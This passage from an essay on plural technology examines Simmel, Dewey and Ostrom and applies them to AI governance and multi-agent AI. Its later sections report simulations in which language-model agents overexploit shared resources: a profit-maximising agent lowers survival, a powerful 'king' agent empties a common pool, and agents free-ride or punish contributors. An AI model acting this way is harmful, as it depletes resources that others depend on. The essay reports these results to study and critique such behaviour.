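In the simplest version of the model, the risk does not depend on how far ahead the leader is. Two evenly matched firms then do better by keeping pace with safety once the yearly risk exceeds the yearly profit growth they would give up. If profits grew by 10 percent a year when both raced and 5 percent when both kept pace, keeping pace would be better once the risk exceeded about 5 percent a year.

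When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Competition in the model therefore doesn't always lead to a race, but this is not very reassuring, because the firms care only about their own profits. In the example, they would still prefer racing at a risk of 4 percent a year, or about one in three over ten years.

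Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A plural future would therefore need ways to find out what each developer has built. It would probably also need governments to act on behalf of everyone else a disaster would harm.

### Failing together, or falling behind one

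Many actors can also get bad results without racing each other. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI reservation services in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, pricing systems react to the apparent demand, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

Some people conclude that one well-designed system would be safer than many. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this unfairly compares a single system that works as intended with a group of systems that nobody understands. A single system would also have to operate among people and institutions that react to it, and if its goals were slightly wrong, no independent system would be there to catch the error. These points make the comparison fairer, but they don't show that the plural arrangement would be safer.

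They also doubt that competition alone will produce cooperation. Cooperation tends to evolve when the same partners meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish cheating. AI agents may act anonymously, and their owners can retrain them. People would have to supply the missing conditions, for example through reputation systems and enforceable rules.

A plural order could also end if one member pulled far ahead of the rest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence could completely dominate the losers. They recommend international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that general intelligence may first emerge from a "patchwork" of more limited agents with complementary skills, so the first general intelligence might not be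 a single machine.

Neither argument rules out domination. A company is also a patchwork of people with limited skills, and companies sometimes take over whole markets. A rival could do great harm without dominating anyone completely. A plural order would need to be able to stop a member that was gaining too much power while the others were still strong enough to do so.

### Many perspectives in one machine

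A single system might contain the diversity that plural technologists want. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and to a related model without that training. After controlling for the length of the reasoning, they found that R1 was about 21 percentage points more likely to shift between perspectives and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views.

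In another experiment, the researchers rewarded small models only for correct, properly formatted answers. The models began to produce self-questioning and shifts in perspective in their reasoning, though they had not been trained to do so. If debate improves reasoning and one machine can carry out that debate internally, the claim that intelligence is social supports a single system about as well as it supports many.

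Plural technologists could reply that the perspectives in one model come from the same training, so they probably share many errors. But separate models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

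The same researchers simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 percent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those rejected may have been poor candidates, but the result shows how little variety different models can provide.

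Weyl's statistical argument therefore gives little support to having every institution consult a different company's model. It gives more support to keeping people involved in decisions, as long as they have sources of information other than the models.

A better objection to a single system that contains many perspectives is that one party controls it. Evans and colleagues are enthusiastic about debate within models, but they hold that no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. Workers who disagree with their employer can strike, but if the employer's AI contains a perspective that favors the workers, the employer can retrain the model.

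## The book Plurality on Simmel and Dewey, 2024

In their 2021 essay against general AI, Siddarth and colleagues mentioned Dewey in a footnote and did not mention Simmel. Three years later, in the *Plurality* chapter *Connected Society*, Weyl, Tang and their collaborators traced plural technology to four founders of a social science of overlapping groups: the economist Henry George, Simmel, Dewey and the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

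Weyl and Tang argue that modern democracies treat people as interchangeable atoms and the nation state as the whole that contains them. One owner holds the house, one state issues the passport, and every ballot counts the same. They accept that this simplicity was useful. For instance, outsiders could buy land without learning local customs, and a welfare office could pay pensions from a single list.

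Henry George, who campaigned for a land tax in the late nineteenth century, described a settler who picks a plot on an empty savannah. Others settle nearby for company, a city grows up, and her descendants become rich without doing much. George concluded that the value of the land belonged to the community. Weyl and Tang ask which community that is in the San Francisco Bay Area, and find that the local cities, two universities, California, the United States and the whole world each have some claim. They admit that George hardly considered such questions, so the argument about multiple communities is their own.

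Wiener coined "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Weyl and Tang report that he thought hopes of applying his work to society were mostly false, which makes him a reluctant founder. They also trace the word to a Greek image of a ship directed by its many oarsmen. Wiener took it from the Greek for "steersman", so their small mistake replaces a single controller with many.

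Simmel and Dewey therefore have to carry most of the argument.

### Allen's connected society

The chapter's title comes from the political philosopher Danielle Allen. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang credit her with the ethical part of their programme, the idea that societies succeed by harnessing their diversity. Allen published the article "A Connected Society" in 2013 and developed the idea in *Toward a Connected Society* (2016).

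Allen distinguishes three kinds of social tie. Bonding ties join relatives, close friends and people who are alike. Bridging ties cross lines such as race, class, age and religion. Linking ties join people at different levels of a hierarchy, such as a manager and a clerk. A connected society protects bonding ties and has as many active bridging ties as possible. Bonding ties mostly form by themselves, but bridging ties usually need institutions such as schools, armies and political bodies. This work never ends, because some bridging ties turn into bonding ties and the institutions then have to start bridging the next division.

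Allen's main reason is that knowledge travels along social ties. People who find a job through someone they know usually hear about it from a distant acquaintance, because their close friends know much the same things they do. Segregation blocks this flow of knowledge, and Allen cites an economic model in which it can make groups unequal even if they start with the same skills and opportunities. She also reports that more connected societies are more equal in health, education and income, though this could partly be because people mix more easily when they are already equal.

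Allen was writing about racial inequality in the United States, and her test of a connected society is whether people in a poor, segregated neighbourhood hear about the new factory. Weyl and Tang write about diversity as a fuel for progress. A software company could meet their test by getting excellent ideas from engineers of twenty nationalities, even if its cleaners' children attended a segregated school.

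In a note, Allen cites Dewey for the idea that ties between communities create "latent publics", because they help communities discover new alliances. This idea deserves more attention than a note because it bears on Dewey's main problem, which was that people harmed by the same thing often don't know it. A fisher with a cousin on a farm upstream is more likely to find out about the fertilizer.

### A web or a set of circles

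Weyl and Tang call Simmel a pioneer of the idea of social networks, which is a standard view. *Personal Networks*, a Cambridge University Press reader, begins its section on the field's early foundations with extracts from his work.

Weyl and Tang add that Simmel "accidentally" gave network thinking a name, but this claim is shakier. Reinhard Bendix, translating Simmel in 1955, considered the literal phrase "intersection of social circles" almost meaningless and wrote "web of group-affiliations" instead. Weyl and Tang call this a mistranslation, although Bendix chose the wording deliberately. Nicholas Spykman had already used the literal phrase in English thirty years earlier, as a heading in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*. The introduction to the *Plurality* chapter also credits Simmel himself with originating the idea of the "web", which doesn't fit their account of Bendix.

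The choice of word matters for plural technology because the threads of a web join points two at a time. The image of a web therefore leaves out the choir, as Breiger's multiplied tables did, whereas the literal phrase keeps it.

Weyl and Tang say that Bendix's word "eventually went 'worldwide'", as the World Wide Web, but concede that the lines of influence are hard to trace and call the connection only possible. In *Plural Publics*, Jain, Siddarth and Weyl (2023) had suggested more confidently that the term "may well have arisen" from the translation of Simmel. Neither text offers evidence that anyone who named the web had read Bendix. Tim Berners-Lee, who chose the name, explained it by the system's structure, in which anything can link to anything else, which mathematicians call a graph, or web. The resemblance to Bendix's title is probably a coincidence.

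### Simmel between Weber and Durkheim

*Plurality* places Simmel between two other founders of sociology, Max Weber and Émile Durkheim. Weyl and Tang consider Weber an individualist and a deep influence on libertarianism, and Durkheim a collectivist and a deep influence on technocracy. They regard both positions as extreme simplifications of Simmel's richer one.

This confuses a method with a political doctrine. Weber wanted sociologists to explain institutions through the actions of the people in them, which implies nothing about how much power a state should have. He was a German nationalist who wanted a strong state, and earlier in the same chapter Weyl and Tang present him as the thinker who canonized the modern state. He therefore fits poorly as a forerunner of libertarianism. Durkheim fits his role badly too, because he held views that a plural technologist could endorse. He argued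 in 1893 that people become more individual as they divide up their work, and he later wanted occupational associations to stand between citizens and the state.

Simmel was also closer to Weber than the contrast implies. In a passage that Spykman translates in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Simmel observes that biologists had stopped explaining the body by a mysterious life force and looked at how its organs affect one another. Similarly, he wanted social scientists to come "nearer and nearer to the individual operations which produce the social structure." Simmel and Weber knew each other well, and on this point they had more in common than either had with Durkheim.

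Weyl and Tang report Simmel's 1908 chapter more accurately when they write that individuality emerges from intersecting groups, though they leave out his view that no set of groups ever contains the whole of a person. They describe the drawback of individuality as feeling isolated and misunderstood, while Spykman, in his digest *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, emphasizes the loss of the "complete certainty" that came with belonging to a single group.

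The chapter then moves from description to recommendation in one sentence, concluding that identity systems "would need to mirror" the overlapping structure of modern life. Simmel drew no such conclusion, and privacy is a good reason to resist it. A passport that records only a name, a birth date and a nationality doesn't show a border guard what other groups the holder belongs to. A few paragraphs later, Weyl and Tang report Simmel's observation that shared secrets help a new group form and act together. An identity system that mirrored people's groups would make those secrets harder to keep.

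### Natural polities

*Plurality* attributes to Dewey the idea that political borders rarely match the people whom a problem affects. Weyl (2019) had already worked out a version of this idea, without mentioning Dewey, in *The Political Philosophy Of RadicalxChange*. He wrote it on behalf of that movement, which experiments with new political and economic institutions. He started from what economists call increasing returns: people who work together can produce far more than the sum of what they could produce alone. In his view, private owners turn this surplus into monopoly, and states usually have the wrong borders to govern it.

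Weyl calls the people who are affected by a decision and know about it the natural polity, and the electorate that makes the decision the actual polity. He expects trouble whenever the two differ, which can happen in three ways:

- The electorate may be much larger than the affected group and oppress it. Weyl's example is Myanmar, where the arrival of democratic rule seems to have inflamed the Buddhist majority's hostility to the Muslim Rohingya. (The army that carried out the killings did not answer to voters, so the case is weaker than he suggests.)
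- The electorate may be too small. Each country's voters decide on its greenhouse gas emissions, although the whole world feels the effects.
- The two groups may cut across each other. The Nile passes through at least half a dozen countries, and in most of them the people who live along it are a minority.

Weyl therefore warned against giving existing states large new powers without new checks. He discussed a proposal for the US government to run a fund that would hold 30 to 70 percent of the shares in American public companies. American voters would then control firms with many of their workers and customers abroad.

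The warning is sensible, but the theory depends on knowing who belongs to the natural polity, and Weyl's examples show how hard this is. For decisions about migration, he counts people who would like to live in rich countries, but people who already live there are obviously affected too. He accepts that some people should count for more than others. One of his suggestions is quadratic voting, in which everyone receives the same number of credits and spends them on the issues they care about most. This lets people show how much a decision matters to them, but only if they realize it affects them.

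Weyl's definition has the same gap. Until the schoolteacher traced the poor catches to the mill, the villagers in the river example were affected but not knowledgeable, so they would not have belonged to Weyl's natural polity. Dewey considered such people the hardest and most important case.

### Publics as private channels

Jain and colleagues then used the word "public" in a different sense, to mean a digital channel whose members are confident about the context of their messages. By context they mean background that is common knowledge among the members. A joke between nurses at the end of a night shift depends on that background. If someone posts a screenshot of it, patients' families may read it as cruelty. The researcher danah boyd calls this "context collapse". Jain and colleagues expected generative AI to make it worse, and pointed to scammers who were already using voice clips from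 the internet to imitate their victims' relatives.

They discuss five tools for keeping messages in context:

| Tool | What it does | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Shows everyone the same messages | Members can take screenshots, and nobody knows who is paying attention |
| Deniable or disappearing messages | Leave outsiders without proof of who wrote what | People may believe a leak without proof |
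| Distributed ledger | Keeps identical records on many computers | The computers' owners may never read the records |
| Identity certificate | Lets people prove that they belong | Thieves can steal the digital keys |
| End-to-end encryption | Lets only the members' devices read messages | The group needs a reliable list of its members |

Deniable messages are the least familiar. Suppose Ana sends Ben a message with a digital signature that either of them could have produced. Ben knows he didn't produce it, so he can be sure it came from Ana. If he shows it to Carla, she can't rule out that he forged it. Jain and colleagues expect deniable messages to become more useful as convincing fakes spread and people start to demand proof. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but any member can still copy a message and pass it on, so Jain and colleagues are too optimistic when they say it prevents information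 from moving between publics.

Jain and colleagues write that their idea of a public owes much to Dewey, and to Simmel on shared secrets. It does owe much to Simmel, but it has moved far from Dewey. In Dewey's example of merchants who plan to corner a market, the public is everyone who would pay the higher prices. Jain and colleagues would count the merchants' encrypted group chat, in which everyone understands the plan perfectly, as a public, but not the buyers, who have never met or exchanged a message.

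Jain and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could abuse their tools. But the difficulty is their definition of a public, which covers people who talk to one another instead of people who bear the consequences. Dewey's publics also need disclosure rather than secrecy, because the buyers can't organize until somebody publishes what the merchants are doing.

Private channels can still help a public before it declares itself. For example, workers who have discovered a shared grievance may need to talk without their manager before they announce a union. Jain and colleagues illustrate this well with Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that a despot readily forgives his subjects for not loving him as long as they don't love one another.

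### The debate that Lippmann never joined

Jain and colleagues credited Dewey with the concept of "emergent publics", and in *Plurality* Weyl and Tang say he used this term. In the passage they quote at the head of their chapter, Dewey writes of a "new public", and a few lines later of a "newly forming public". "Emergent" is apparently a later reader's word. It makes the process sound smoother than Dewey thought it was, since he expected a new public to remain "long inchoate".

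Weyl and Tang also write that Dewey's views emerged from a series of debates with Walter Lippmann, whom they describe as a left-wing technocrat. Schudson (2008), in *The "Lippmann-Dewey Debate" and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, argues that there was never a debate. Dewey reviewed two of Lippmann's books, mostly with praise, in 1922 and 1925, then gave the lectures in Ohio that became *The Public and Its Problems*. Schudson knows of no reply from Lippmann, and of nobody at the time who saw the reviews as a notable clash. Liberal scholars, above all the media scholar James Carey, presented this as a debate in the 1980s and 1990s. Later historians have taken up Schudson's finding, but the mistake that Weyl and Tang repeat is still common in accounts of American democracy.

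The mistake affects how they present both men. Lippmann wanted experts to inform officials and leave the decisions to them, so he was not proposing government by technocrats. He also thought that everyone, even the most brilliant professor, is an outsider on nearly every public question. Schudson agrees that Lippmann had too much faith in experts but does not consider him an enemy of democracy.

Dewey did not "fully" embrace Lippmann's criticism, although Weyl and Tang say he did. In 1925 he suggested that Lippmann might be attacking a theory of democracy that no practising democrat had ever held. Weyl and Tang quote him as calling *Public Opinion* the most effective indictment of democracy as people then understood it, but a longer quotation in an article on the website Brewminate includes "perhaps" before that judgment.

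### Mirrors without officers

New connections between people are hard to see, so someone has to point them out. Weyl and Tang call people who do this "mirrors". A mirror notices a new form of interdependence, such as the link between carbon emissions and a warming climate, explains it by word and deed, and so helps the people involved become a public. Weyl and Tang say Dewey had "social science experts" in mind for this role, but that they could equally be called entrepreneurs, leaders or founders. Their examples include George Washington, union leaders and the people who set up rural electricity cooperatives and the United Nations.

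Dewey's work gives good support to the point about noticing. He called invention "a peculiarly personal act" and thought new ideas come from private people, whom states at best leave alone. The schoolteacher in the river example was a mirror in this sense.

The leading has much less support. In Dewey's account, experts discover facts and publish them. The historian Thomas Bender, quoted by Schudson, writes that Dewey denied intellectuals "the authority to prescribe solutions", which is most of what a founder does. Oddly, the noticing part of a mirror's work also resembles what Lippmann wanted from his experts, who were to represent "the unseen", including people who have no vote and people not yet born. Washington is a particularly awkward example because Dewey complained that even democracies treat a winning general as if he had a "quasi-divine appointment to political office".

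According to Weyl and Tang, the mirror's role fades once the new public can govern itself, just as Washington went home to Mount Vernon. They expect new publics to reshape existing jurisdictions, but they don't describe who would hold office in them. Dewey calls a public without officers "unorganized and formless", and the fishing village needed its warden as well as its schoolteacher. Weyl and Tang's own examples all needed officers too. Unions, cooperatives and the United Nations have permanent staff, and Washington left behind a president, a Congress and courts when he retired.

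Because the chapter leaves out officers, it also misses what Dewey considered the most serious problem of government, which is that every officer, including every voter, has private interests as well as public duties. He thought that routine, the glare of high position and the difficulty of finding out what the public needs did more damage than outright dishonesty. When socialists proposed taking industry out of private hands, he replied that "the public has no hands except those of individual human beings". The reply applies equally to the founders of technology companies. Many of them keep voting control for decades, much like the officers described in the passage at the head of the chapter, who hold on to power after the public that appointed them has passed away.

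Weyl and Tang dismiss voting in nation states as a pale shadow of true democracy. Dewey agreed that choosing and supervising officials was not the most inspiring meaning of democracy, but he saw it as an attempt to stop people from using public power for private ends. Mirrors who are expected to leave voluntarily are no substitute for this check on officials.

The state also has a larger place in Dewey's theory than in Weyl and Tang's. They call it just one social grouping among many. Dewey's description of it as a "distinctive and secondary form of association" sounds similar, and he thought it should usually ignore friendships, churches and scientific societies. But once a group's actions seriously affect outsiders, he thought the claims of the organized public come first and may require rebuilding the group from within.

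Dewey also expected private inventions to become public responsibilities as they aged. He wrote that one person may cut a track through a forest, but highways are usually public. He even imagined that business owners might one day ask the state to take over routine manufacturing so that they could work on something newer. In this account, founders handle the early stage of an invention and officials handle the later one, but *Plurality* describes only the early stage.

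### Organized publics and sampled ones

The political scientists Farrell and Han (2025) draw on Dewey in *AI and Democratic Publics* to criticize a different shortcut. Much research on AI and democracy concerns mini-publics, small groups of citizens whom organizers choose at random to mirror the population. They deliberate for a limited time and go home. AI might run many such groups at once, or summarize their views. One experimental system, the Habermas Machine, looks for statements that people who disagree can all accept.

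Farrell and Han doubt that randomly sampled groups can replace parties, unions and movements. They see democracy as a repeated game with no last round. A party that loses an election hands over power partly because it expects to compete again, and rival groups keep their bargains for the same reason. A random sample breaks up after it reports, so it has no future dealings to protect and no followers to win over. People also form many of their opinions by acting with others, so a precise picture of what they think today leaves out what they might accept after months of bargaining.

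One of Farrell and Han's examples is the public that formed around an algorithm for deciding which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had other ideas of fairness. They reached a rough consensus after a decade, which is a very long time for somebody who needs a kidney. A mini-public might have produced a reasonable answer in a few weekends, though Farrell and Han would reply that fewer people would have accepted it.

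The other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that brings together churches, 46 Muslim centres and neighbourhood organizations, about 500 child-care centres and groups of rural workers. Its organizers meet for four hours every second Monday. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which outraged ISAIAH's progressive Christians and pleased many of its Muslim, rural and Black members. The coalition held together after difficult negotiations. In 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

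This account relies on the coalition's former director, and one success doesn't show how often such coalitions fall apart. Farrell and Han accept that ISAIAH is unusual, and that lasting associations can do great harm, as they did in Weimar Germany. They also stretch Dewey's idea of a public a little. His public would include every Minnesotan whom the state's child-care policy seriously affects, whether or not they had joined anything, while ISAIAH speaks for those who have organized. A random sample at least gives a single parent who has no time for Monday meetings a chance of a seat.

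Farrell and Han's criticism applies to plural technology's best-known success, because the 447 Taiwanese citizens who discussed online scams were a mini-public. The assembly still fits their recommendations, since they think citizen juries can supplement ordinary politics, and an elected legislature with organized parties passed the law. But nearly everyone dislikes scams, so the case provides little evidence about whether a sample of strangers could have kept ISAIAH's members together over abortion.

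The argument is even stronger against simulated opinion, in which a language model answers questions as though it were a particular kind of voter. A simulated voter can't join a strike, and nobody has to keep a promise to it, even though its answers may predict survey results quite well.

Farrell and Han would rather see research on how AI affects lasting groups. A campaign that uses AI to send each kind of voter a different message may win an election, but its supporters will have little reason to stand by one another afterwards. A tool like the Habermas Machine might give the members of a coalition such as ISAIAH more reason to do so, if the coalition used it to find out what they still had in common.

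## Ostrom applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

Weyl and Tang expect new publics to govern themselves, but they don't describe who would hold office in them. Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying groups that had councils, guards and penalties, so her work is an obvious source for what their account lacks. Plural technologists have used it surprisingly little. Most people who apply Ostrom to AI either write about international governance or simulate AI agents sharing a resource.

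### Who cites Ostrom

In the chapter outline for *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang name George, Simmel, Wiener, Dewey, Hannah Arendt and Danielle Allen as pioneers of plural thinking about society, but not Ostrom. The chapter closest to her subject, *Property and Contract*, covers sharing data, storage and computing power. It cites the social theorist Karl Polanyi, who argued that land and labour are treated as uniform commodities but are not, and it makes the same point about data.

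A 2026 programme by Weyl, Evans and White, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, doesn't mention Ostrom either, although parts of it resemble her work. It proposes that AI agents start with small exchanges and build a record of reliability, much as neighbours on an irrigation canal do. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, start from "power-sharing liberalism", a political philosophy that links human flourishing to stable democracy and economic empowerment. By their own summary, the roadmap defines the harms of technology, reviews the frameworks that governments already use, sets out the alternative and works through the tasks of governing. They base it on a view of what politics is for, whereas Ostrom based her work on a large collection of cases.

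The clearest link between Ostrom and plural technology is the work of Divya Siddarth, a leading plural technologist. In December 2021, Siddarth helped write *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), which describes a data commons as a system in which the people who use or produce a shared data resource govern it together. *How AI Fails Us*, which Siddarth also co-wrote, appeared the same month and does not cite Ostrom. It would therefore be an exaggeration to call Ostrom a founder of plural technology in the way that Simmel and Dewey are.

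### Already polycentric, or better polycentric?

Writers on AI governance use "polycentric" to make two different claims. One is that many bodies now make rules for AI and none is in charge. The other is that AI should be governed this way.

The evidence supports the description up to a point. Scholars of international relations call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a "regime complex". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a count of more than a hundred institutions in the AI regime complex, which cluster in Europe and differ little in what they do. That similarity is a bad sign. The police departments that Ostrom studied rarely duplicated one another's work, and they needed only a few crime laboratories. A hundred bodies that all publish principles for trustworthy AI would largely be duplicating one another's work.

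The Ostroms' idea of a polycentric system also required shared rules and somewhere to take disputes. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* describes how dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest the existing rules instead of working within them, which political scientists call competitive regime creation. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea of a regime complex fits the governance of commercial AI reasonably well but not strategic development such as military AI, where rival blocs run separate programmes. If that is right, AI governance is polycentric mainly in commercial AI, where the stakes are lower.

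Some writers have dropped shared rules from the definition of "polycentric". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with one another, calls governance "polycentric" when it emerges from independent participants without a central authority, and "federated" when organizations deploy agents under a common framework that binds them all. The federated arrangement is much closer to what Vincent Ostrom meant by polycentric. A company that chose the "polycentric" option after reading his work could end up with the arrangement he had warned about, independent centres with nothing binding them.

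Blomquist and Schröder, who specialize in polycentric governance, observe in *Seeing Polycentrically* that "a multitude of governance types qualify as polycentric", and treat the idea as a lens for examining a case. This helps us see who decides what. But if nearly every arrangement qualifies, we learn little about whether AI governance works by calling it polycentric.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) moves from description to recommendation within a paragraph. It notes that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate efforts to make AI rules compatible, then suggests that this environment may suit the problem better than a hierarchy would, citing Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries. Those studies showed that some groups with the right institutions manage such resources well, but they give no reason to think that whatever arrangement happens to exist will work.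 *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls a similarly hopeful account of experimentation among international bodies "very glass-half full", at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point.

Other writers make the recommendation openly:

- *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites Ostrom for the view that overlapping authorities give a system backups and let it adapt. It would coordinate globally on catastrophic concentrations of power and leave societies free to experiment with the rest.
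- *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) wants oversight spread across developers, the organizations that use AI, regulators and the public, so that it doesn't depend on "a single fragile layer".

*The Digital Gorilla* makes the more useful distinction because it considers which decisions need many centres before recommending them. But the backup argument holds only if one centre can do another's job when that centre fails. If developers test a model, hospitals monitor it and only regulators can withdraw it, no one else can withdraw it when the regulators fail.

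### Six hospitals and one model

A hypothetical case shows how far Ostrom's principles apply to AI. Six hospitals pool the records of 400,000 patients and train a model that warns doctors of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They jointly own the model and share a computer cluster for retraining it.

| Principle | What the hospitals could do | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
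| Clear boundaries | List the members, the records each supplies and the staff who may use them | Someone can copy the data and leave the original in place, so nobody notices a theft |
| Rules that fit, and costs that match benefits | Let each hospital set its own alarm threshold and pay according to use | A small hospital may benefit most and have the least to give |
| A say in the rules | Give every hospital a vote | The patients have no vote unless the hospitals add one |
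| Monitoring | Check the quality of records, missed cases and computing time | Privacy rules limit who may look at the records |
| Graduated sanctions | Warn first, then cut a hospital's computing time, then suspend it | Suspension also takes the warnings away from that hospital's patients |
| Conflict resolution | Appoint a panel to decide whether a missed case came from bad records or careless use | Doctors may disagree about the cause |
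| Recognition by government | Get approval from the health and privacy regulators | The hospitals cannot opt out of safety law by agreeing among themselves |
| Nested layers | Divide decisions among wards, hospitals, the consortium and the state | A fault in the model may belong to no layer in particular |

Most of this is sensible, and the hospitals have some advantages over Ostrom's fishers. There are only six of them, they know one another, and they expect to deal with one another for decades. The computers fit Ostrom's work best. Suppose each hospital wants 150 hours a week, or 900 in total, on a cluster that can supply 600. Every hour one hospital uses is then unavailable to the others. The hospitals could copy the irrigators of Chhattis Mauja, so that a hospital that pays a quarter of the cost gets a quarter of the hours. The logs will show if any hospital exceeds its share.

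Unlike fish, data are not used up when people use them. A model can learn from a patient's record repeatedly without altering it. Hospitals that pool patient records can also keep outsiders away from them fairly easily, so the pooled data belong with theatres rather than fisheries in the Ostroms' table of goods. According to the Bennett School (2020), a public policy institute at Cambridge, the usual commons problem can be tackled by handing out private rights, whereas the challenge with data is to design common rights, because most of their value comes from combining them. For example, a doctor can tell whether a heartbeat is worrying only by knowing what is normal in the population. The Bennett School still considers Ostrom's principles the right place to start, provided that people reinterpret them.

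The main change is that the hospitals need to worry about people giving too little instead of taking too much. Suppose it costs a hospital $60,000 to have doctors check and label its records properly, and the better model that results is worth $20,000 to each of the six. If all six do the work, each gains $120,000 for its $60,000. But a hospital that skips it still gets $100,000 from the other five at no cost. Each hospital is better off skipping, whatever the others do, but if all six skip, they gain nothing. So the rules have to cover contributions, and *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) words Ostrom's boundary principle to include who may contribute to a resource as well as who may take from it. Unlike a lobster fisher who stays at home, a hospital that supplies careless records makes the shared resource worse for everyone, so it also matters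 who may contribute.

Protecting privacy makes contributions harder to monitor. Weyl and colleagues recommend cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result from data that none of them can see, and mention disease modelling as a use. With federated learning, for instance, each hospital trains the model on its own machines and shares only the changes to the model. This protects patients well, but the other five hospitals can't open a sample of records to check the labels. Ostrom's most successful groups relied on members or their own guards to do that kind of checking. The hospitals would have to test quality indirectly, perhaps by seeing whether the model improves when a hospital's changes are included.

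The most serious misfit is that the people harmed may not belong to the group that makes the rules. Fishers who take too many lobsters reduce their own future catch. If the six hospitals raise the alarm threshold to save money, the harm falls on patients who never joined the consortium and can't tell that the model missed them. The consortium could also sell the model to a seventh hospital whose patient population hardly appears in the records. It could do either and still meet all eight principles, in the sense that its members make, monitor and enforce their own rules. The definition that Ruhaak and colleagues use allows this, because the people who govern a data commons may be its users "and/or" the producers of the data, and here the users are hospitals while the data come from patients.

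Dewey's theory covers this gap better than Ostrom's. The patients are a public in his sense because they are affected by dealings they took no part in, and they need officers with the power to inspect the model. In practice, that means patient representatives with votes, published figures on missed cases and a regulator who can switch the model off.

### Five agents and a lake

If AI agents start to manage shared resources, it matters whether they can sustain them as Ostrom's villagers did. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test this. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught and then talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers.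 In two other versions, the agents graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

The agents can each catch ten tons a month forever, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. But if each takes 15 tons in a single month, only 25 remain, and these grow to 50. If the agents then go back to ten tons each, they empty the lake. They would have to drop to five tons each to keep the stock at 50.

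Of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in eight of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in seven. Eight models never did, and several of these destroyed the resource in the first month of every run. Preventing the agents from talking to each other increased overuse by 22 percent among the four best models. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount extended survival by about four months on average, which suggests that many of the failures came from poor arithmetic and foresight more than from a lack of goodwill.

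Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit. GPT-4o's survival rate dropped from 53 to 33 percent. In one successful run, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they had no way to fine it or bar it from the lake. Punishment and excuses together made up about 1 percent of what agents said to one another.

Those scores came from 2024 models and are now out of date, but better models don't seem to have eliminated the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gave language-model agents a shared supply of energy and reports that they drew it down in a self-defeating way, even though the study had calculated a sustainable level of use.

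### Caps, laws and fines

Later simulations added some of the institutions that GovSim lacked. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent has more power than the others. A "king" can take everything left in the pool, while a "boss" can take at most $30 a round. As king, GPT-5 emptied the pool within two to four rounds, but the pool lasted all 12 rounds when GPT-5 was boss. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, the pool lasted more than three times as long under a boss as under a king.

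This is a striking result about limits on power, but the study misreads Ostrom when it likens the cap to her graduated sanctions. Those penalties rise with repeat offences, whereas the boss cannot exceed the cap even once. The study also says that graduated sanctions are one of the strongest predictors of success in Ostrom's framework. In the review by Cox and colleagues, they were among the weaker predictors, well behind monitors who answer to the users.

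*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes closest to what Ostrom studied. Five agents choose how much fish to catch, discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. Rules that pass stay in force from round to round. In one setting, the lake cannot feed all five agents through fishing alone, whatever rules they pass. Ostrom never claimed that good institutions would save a resource too small for the people who depend on it.

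Fines work less well among agents than among people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish one another after contributing to a shared fund. Punishment did not improve cooperation at any model size tested, and agents who contributed more were punished more. Some of Ostrom's players also punished the wrong people, but mostly out of revenge. The agents weren't taking revenge. Being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next, and the models that showed the pattern most strongly already showed it in the first round. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Models that reason at length before answering tended to free-ride, so better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee better cooperation.

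Copying Ostrom's institutions into software calls for caution because an institution that works for people may rely on shame, anger or a sense of fairness. A language model may have learned to write about these without responding to them as people do.

### Thirty agents who can leave

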